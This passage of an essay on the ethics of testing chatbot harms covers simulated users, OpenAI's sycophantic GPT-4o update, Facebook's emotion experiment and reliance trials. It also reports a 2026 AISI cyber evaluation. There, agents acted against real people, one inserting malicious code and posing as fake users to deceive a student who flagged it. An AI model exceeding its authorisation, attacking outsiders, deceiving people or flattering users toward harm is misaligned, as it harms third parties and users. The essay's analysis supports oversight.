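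A correlation of 0.85 means that GPT-4 was good at telling large effects from small ones, but its predicted sizes could still be wrong. Predictions of 4, 8 and 12 points would correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 3. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 did overestimate the effects. It also describes a replication of 156 psychology and management experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. On sensitive subjects such as race and gender, the share of main effects that models reproduced fell from 77% to 42%.

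Changes of opinion are harder to simulate. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 391 people in the UK about three topics, such as weight-loss drugs, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each. Six models then simulated each participant, using that person's demographic details, personality scores and starting opinion. Five of the six models showed no overall bias in either direction, but predictions for individuals were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model.

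The models' simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. The models' rankings of the most convincing comments were almost unrelated to the participants' rankings. When the six models also had to predict the starting opinions, all of them got both the starting and final opinions wrong. A researcher would therefore have to survey people before simulating them.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* found only slight agreement between models and people about which arguments change minds, with scores of 0.08 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Models gave too little weight to emotional appeals. This is a serious weakness if they are to replace people in manipulation research, where appeals to fear and guilt are among the main tactics.

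Simulated people can also be implausibly easy to persuade. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested six persuaders on three kinds of simulated person. Five of the persuaders were leading AI models, and the sixth only repeated that the statement under discussion was true or false. Two kinds of simulated person were built by prompting a language model in the usual way. The repeater ranked second against one of these and first against the other, and in one conversation it moved a simulated person's belief about internet censorship from 3% to 92%. The repeater ranked last against the third kind, which kept a record of several linked beliefs and updated them by fixed rules.

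Moore and colleagues had collected 255 conversations between AI and real people for comparison. A model judge rated the third kind of simulated person about as human-like as the real participants, and the other two much lower. But the three kinds of simulated person had almost identical errors when compared with real people who started from similar beliefs. The researchers call the findings provisional.

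In ordinary conversations, simulated users tend to be too helpful. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for resemblance to people, while different groups of people scored 92.7 compared with each other. Simulated customers gave all their information at the start and seldom objected to mistakes. This made the AI agent's work easier, and it succeeded more often with them than with real customers. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also found a large gap between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

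The gap between simulated and real users varies across groups of people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, compared simulated users with real ones in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

### Checking the simulator requires the missing data

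A developer could try to close these gaps by training the simulator on human data. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, tested this with two completed field trials that had encouraged COVID-19 vaccination, one in Ghana and one in Sweden. Official records showed who was vaccinated. The researchers trained some models on related studies and others on a pilot sample, consisting of a fifth of the trial's own participants. They then compared the models' predictions with what happened among people outside the pilot. One of the Swedish treatments was a payment of 200 kronor:

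| Source | Effect of the payment on vaccination (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Real participants outside the pilot | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o without extra training | 4.2 |
| Four models trained on related studies | 45, 20, 8 and −5 |
| Four models trained on the pilot | 1.6 to 2.8 |
| The pilot's own result | 1.6 |

GPT-4o's estimate matches the published figure, but the model was trained after the trial was published, so its training data may have included the result. The models trained on the pilot predicted overall vaccination rates well, but their estimates of the treatments' effects mostly reproduced the pilot's, including its random errors. Across all five Swedish treatments, these models did no better than a forecast of no effect.

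The models Batistoni and colleagues trained had learned who tends to get vaccinated, but not how a payment changes that. Larger models might do better, but their training data is also more likely to include accounts of the trial.

Using simulation to replace forbidden experiments is therefore circular. To trust a simulator's estimate of how often a tactic works on people in crisis, researchers need to compare it with the rate among real people in crisis. Ethics rules that forbid the experiment can also prevent this check, and researchers who already knew the real rate would hardly need the simulator. Hullman and colleagues make the more general point that a simulator can match people's answers closely and still badly distort an estimated effect, if its small errors differ between the groups being compared. Researchers can rule this out only with human data.

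One possible answer is to check the simulator on harmless experiments and then extend it to dangerous ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a suggestion that simulations could explore new levels of ethical risk in designs like the Stanford Prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners. If a simulator had correctly predicted a tactic's effect in a dozen unfamiliar groups, its prediction for the next one would deserve some trust. But people in crisis differ from ordinary survey participants in the respects that matter here, and models already do worse on sensitive subjects and on groups poorly represented online.

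Researchers have built simulated users in crisis from limited evidence. The personas in *Lost in Delusion* (2026) draw on 40 published sources about real people who developed or reinforced delusions while talking to chatbots. Such cases usually become public because something went badly wrong, so they are a poor guide to how many similar users came to no harm. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tested nine chatbots on 30 simulated users with conditions such as depression and psychosis, but cautions that these users are not calibrated to real patients. *SimAI* (2026), which put 42 simulated vulnerable users into long conversations with three chatbots, leaves comparison with real conversations to future work "where ethically feasible".

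Researchers can statistically combine a small human sample with many simulated responses, using the human sample to correct the simulator's errors. In the Swedish trial, this improved precision by up to 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to a sample of 1,657. A simple regression on four questions about vaccines did almost as well. The combined method still needs participants from the group being studied, so it can reduce the number of vulnerable people in a study but not replace them all.

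### Uses that survive the circularity

A simulated user doesn't have to be typical to reveal that a chatbot can behave badly. If a chatbot encourages a plausible simulated user to stop taking medication, the developer has found a fault, even if only one real user in a million writes like that. The developer can then change the chatbot and run the same conversation again.

Simulation is also useful for screening. A developer with 500 possible sets of instructions for a chatbot can use simulated users to discard those that produce obvious manipulation, then test only the most promising few on people. Hullman and colleagues describe a similar approach, using simulations to choose which human experiments to run. Instructions that pass may still be unsafe, because simulated users who underrate emotional appeals could miss a chatbot that manipulates people mainly through fear.

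Simulated users can work for comparing models if someone has checked the simulator on a similar task. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested whether they could replace people in ranking AI assistants. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that the simulated and human rankings agreed closely for maths tutoring and document writing. Simulated users are less promising for persuasion, because changing the simulator changed the ranking of the persuaders in tests by Moore and colleagues. A ranking would be more convincing if several different simulators produced it and a small human trial confirmed the top and bottom places.

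Simulation is least useful for estimating how many people a chatbot would harm. Two hypothetical simulators might both correctly predict that a manipulative tactic works on 5% of ordinary adults, but for people in crisis, one might predict 10% and the other 60%. If a chatbot tried the tactic on 10,000 people in crisis, it would succeed with 1,000 of them according to the first simulator and 6,000 according to the second. More runs would make each estimate more precise but would not show which was closer to the truth. To find that out, researchers would need evidence about what happened to real people in crisis who used the chatbot.

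## Effects on people outside reviewed studies

Companies that run chatbots already have some evidence about real users, because they test changes on them. In an A/B test, a company gives some users a new version of its product, leaves the others with the old one, and compares how the two groups behave. This is an experiment on people, but the Common Rule generally doesn't cover it if the company pays for it. OpenAI described one such test in detail after the test gave a misleading result in April 2025.

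### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced their negative emotions.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used to train the model. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The year before, Williams and colleagues had warned about training on such ratings, based on evidence from simulated users. OpenAI's experience supports the warning, although the company also used other rewards and thinks that several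 of the changes contributed.

OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on sets of test prompts, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Staff members' impressions from talking to the model | Some thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
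| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage patterns of a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The experts' unease was hard to weigh against two sets of good results, so OpenAI went ahead with the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

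Researchers could have caught the flattery without human participants by giving the model a few hundred bad plans from invented users and counting how often it praised them. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests specifically tracked it. After the withdrawal, the company began adding such tests.

The A/B test missed the problem even though it involved real users, because it recorded whether they liked the model and not how it affected them. If the chatbot encouraged an angry employee to resign on the spot and she gave it a thumbs-up, the exchange counted as a success. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people acted on the model's bad advice before OpenAI withdrew the model.

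### Facebook's emotional posts

The clearest precedent is Facebook's week-long experiment in 2012 on the news feeds of almost 700,000 users. The paper, which now carries Verma's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), describes it as one of the tests Facebook continually ran to improve the feed. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word of that kind. Facebook hid between 10% and 90% of friends' positive posts from one group, depending on the user, and hid negative posts from another. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random. Users could still see the hidden posts by visiting their friends' own pages.

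The effects were tiny. When Facebook hid positive posts, positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points as a share of what users wrote, and negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. About 620,000 people posted during the week, writing roughly 200 words each, so the largest effect amounts to about one fewer positive word for every five people. Nobody asked users how they felt, and word counts are an indirect measure of mood.

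In standard deviations, that effect was 0.02, even smaller than the 0.034 that Velez and colleagues found after eight weeks of hidden argument. The paper gives 0.001 for its smallest effect, but the test statistic beside it implies about 0.01, so the lower figure is probably a slip. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02, researchers would need this many people in each group:

*n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 39,000*

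Few university teams could recruit that many people, but a platform can do it in an afternoon. The paper argued that such small effects still matter because, at Facebook's size, they could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

The dispute was about consent. The paper counted users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent, but nobody could learn from that general policy that Facebook would hide friends' positive posts for a week to see if users' mood worsened. Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, accepted that the researchers were free to use the data, but was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

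If Facebook had kept the results to itself, users would have had the same experience, but the journal would have had nothing to object to. The episode therefore gave other companies a reason to stop publishing the results of their tests while continuing to run them.

### Reviewed trials of emotional reliance

Researchers can study similar effects on people who have agreed to take part. Two four-week trials in 2025 examined whether people become emotionally reliant on chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) is by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) is by researchers mostly from Oxford and AISI.

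| | Fang and colleagues | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,539 American adults enrolled, 981 completed | 2,028 British adults enrolled, 1,820 completed |
| Use | At least 5 minutes a day | 5–10 minutes each weekday |
| What varied | Text or voice, and type of conversation | How far the chatbot sought a relationship, topic, and memory of earlier conversations |
| Approval | A review board | AISI's research review and an Oxford ethics committee |
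| Safeguards | Mental health resources with every survey, and monitoring for extreme use | A button to end a session and report harm, weekly debriefings, and a full explanation at the end |

Fang and colleagues had participants use GPT-4o for a month. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that participants whose chatbot spoke to them ended the month slightly less dependent on it than those who typed. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.07 points with a neutral voice and 0.11 with an expressive one. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

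That last result does not show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the daily minimum, and people whose month was going badly may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all helped or harmed people. More than 60% of those who enrolled are missing from the results, either because they dropped out or because the researchers excluded them for reasons such as skipping the daily task three days in a row. People who found the chatbot tedious or upsetting may be among them.

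OpenAI already had a reviewed study of emotional dependence on GPT-4o, published in March 2025, when it released the flattering version of the model a month later. It later wrote that its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process.

Kirk and colleagues controlled the chatbot's behaviour more precisely with a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity as it writes, pushing its behaviour in one direction. Their vector controlled relationship-seeking behaviour, which included expressing emotion, claiming to have lived experiences and showing a personal interest in the user. Adding the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, made it warm and sociable, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. The researchers used five settings between these extremes. Unlike a written instruction, the vector is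 hard for users to override by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

In the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People had tired a little of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones, and the two trends together closed the gap by about 0.36 points a session. At that rate, a test that stopped after five sessions would have ended with this advantage:

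*11 − 4 × 0.36 ≈ 9.6 points*

A company that ran a one-week test would have seen nearly all of the early appeal and hardly any of the decline. This is good evidence that OpenAI diagnosed its own mistake correctly, at least for warmth. Warmth and flattery are different but related. In separate tests on the model alone, steering it more strongly towards relationships also made it much more sycophantic.

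Participants' attachment grew even as the appeal of the conversations faded. Those with relationship-seeking versions had sadness scores 6 points higher out of 100 when the week's conversations ended, and at the end of the month they scored about 6 points higher on their inclination to seek AI companionship in future. The warmer versions had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. A moderately warm setting produced the strongest attachment, and the typical commercial model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unsteered model to that setting.

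About 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the chatbot while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one additional person will show this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one. The estimate is one for every 11 if the relationship-seeking chatbot also discusses their feelings and the cold one discusses politics. The pattern comes from a month of ratings and is not a diagnosis of addiction. But if a popular chatbot had an effect of roughly this size, it would affect a very large number of people.

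Participants used the harm button only to report technical problems, and 93% said they had enjoyed the study. This suggests that researchers can expose people to a mildly risky chatbot for a month without hurting them. It also means researchers can learn little about severe harm from the trial. ChatGPT's users in April 2025 had no such button and did not know they had something to report. OpenAI's public explanation served as a partial debriefing, but it could not reach everyone who had already followed the model's advice.

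### A cyber test that reached real people

OpenAI and Facebook knew that they were testing people, but in July 2026 AISI affected people in an experiment that was not supposed to involve any. AISI was measuring how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network, and ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that in 10 of those runs, agents had acted without authorisation against real people and organisations on the live internet.

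The staff had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so the agents did not break out of their test environment. The staff had also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI tested it, or about one in five. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

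In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. Reuters (2026) found the person who caught it, Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who was contributing to software projects to improve his chances of an internship. After he posted a warning about the code, the agent posed as two users and replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong. Demir told Reuters that the arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He checked with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning, and the project's creator rejected the code. Demir learned that he had been arguing with an AI only when AISI contacted him.

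For Demir, this was much like the Zurich experiment, because an AI with false identities tried to change his mind on a public website and he had not agreed to take part. Unlike the Zurich team, AISI had not planned the deception or instructed the AI to deceive. But an ethics committee had at least seen the Zurich proposal, while AISI's report mentions no ethics review of the cyber evaluation. It would have been natural not to hold one, since the only intended subjects were models. AISI did put the trial by Kirk and colleagues through two reviews.

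An experiment on models therefore involves only models if testers contain it, and several failed to in 2026. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI models broke into a real website during a test by Irregular, a safety company. A fictional company in Irregular's simulation had the same name as the website, and the models had internet access by mistake.

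AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledged that people's vigilance had narrowly prevented harm in several cases. It also gave several partial explanations. The task was hard, and errors in some prompts made it look impossible by permitted means. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

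It is unclear how far Mythos 5 understood that its targets were real. The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), describes them as "in practice, real people and organisations". AISI then reran versions of the evaluation in a fully simulated setting. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in these reruns the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

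These reruns show that AISI could study the model's propensity to attack without real targets. Simulation could not have shown whether a student would stand his ground against two apparently knowledgeable strangers. The incident provided one answer, but no review board would have approved testing this the way it happened.

### Sharing what companies already know

One response to these cases is that companies hold much of the evidence researchers lack, and should share it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave some users a flattering chatbot while others kept the earlier one. If it assigned them at random, it has data from a large experiment on flattery that no university could ethically have started. Without exposing anyone else to the model, it could publish how often each group came back, what they talked about, and how the chatbot replied when users proposed something dangerous.

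Privacy concerns make this research harder but don't rule it out. Fang and colleagues had participants' explicit consent to study their conversations, and OpenAI removed identifying details before passing the data to MIT. Facebook's software counted emotional words without any researcher reading a post. A company can also run outside researchers' analyses itself and release only the totals, though outsiders would have to trust that it had run them properly.

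The larger problem is that companies may never have recorded the most important data. OpenAI conceded that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to reveal the flattery in enough detail. Its logs might show that someone asked about stopping their medication and got an encouraging reply, but not whether they stopped. Researchers would have to contact the person to find out, and would again need consent. Company data is therefore good evidence on exposure and propensity, weaker on efficacy, and poor on severity.

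The Coalition for Independent Technology Research called for transparency after the Zurich experiment, and there have been other moves towards openness. The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, but it would apply to a chatbot only if the European Commission designated it as one of these. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations. That would tell users that the model had changed but would not give researchers any data.

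AISI has been more open about its own incident than companies usually are about their product tests. It published a technical report within about a week and planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It has also searched about 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Without such a search, an organisation could miss effects on outsiders and so fail to disclose them.

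### Consent and review for live tests

The other response is to hold live tests to the standards that academics face, including consent. Requiring consent for the A/B test would not have prevented what happened in April 2025. It would have protected the few people in the test, but OpenAI would still have released the same model to everyone else because the testers liked it. Requiring consent only for tests could even make matters worse, because a company could avoid the requirement by releasing a change to all its users without testing it. Any rule should depend on how a change might affect people, regardless of whether the company calls it a test or an update.

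Independent review would have been more useful than a consent form. Before the A/B test began, a reviewer might have exposed its weakness by asking what it would measure besides approval and what result would stop the release. A committee could not examine every change to a chatbot, but it could examine the few that alter how the chatbot responds to people's emotions or that reward it for pleasing them.

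OpenAI proposed two changes that go partly in this direction. It said it would sometimes let interested users opt in to an "alpha" phase, where they try a model before release and give direct feedback. This gives people a choice, but those who volunteer may enjoy flattery as much as anyone, so the company would need to ask them about more than their satisfaction. OpenAI also committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or personality, even if the A/B results look good, though it still decides for itself when to apply that commitment. In April 2025, this would have made more difference than an alpha phase, because some of its testers had already sensed something was wrong.

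Researchers running experiments like AISI's can't ask for consent, because nobody can know in advance whom an agent will approach. They have to protect people through containment instead. AISI is restricting the agents' internet access, monitoring evaluations while they run, and checking that each task has a permitted solution. Security specialists are better placed than an ethics committee to judge these engineering measures, but an ethics reviewer could usefully ask who outside the laboratory an agent could reach and who would tell those people afterwards.

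Chatbot companies could routinely run a trial like the one by Kirk and colleagues before a major change of personality. At the £12 an hour they paid, 2,000 people having twenty ten-minute conversations each would cost about £80,000 in participants' time. The delay would be a greater burden than the money for a company in a competitive market, but OpenAI made only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks, which leaves room for a four-week trial. A trial of ordinary adults could still miss severe effects on a few vulnerable users, so the company would also need to release the change gradually and watch for signs of harm.
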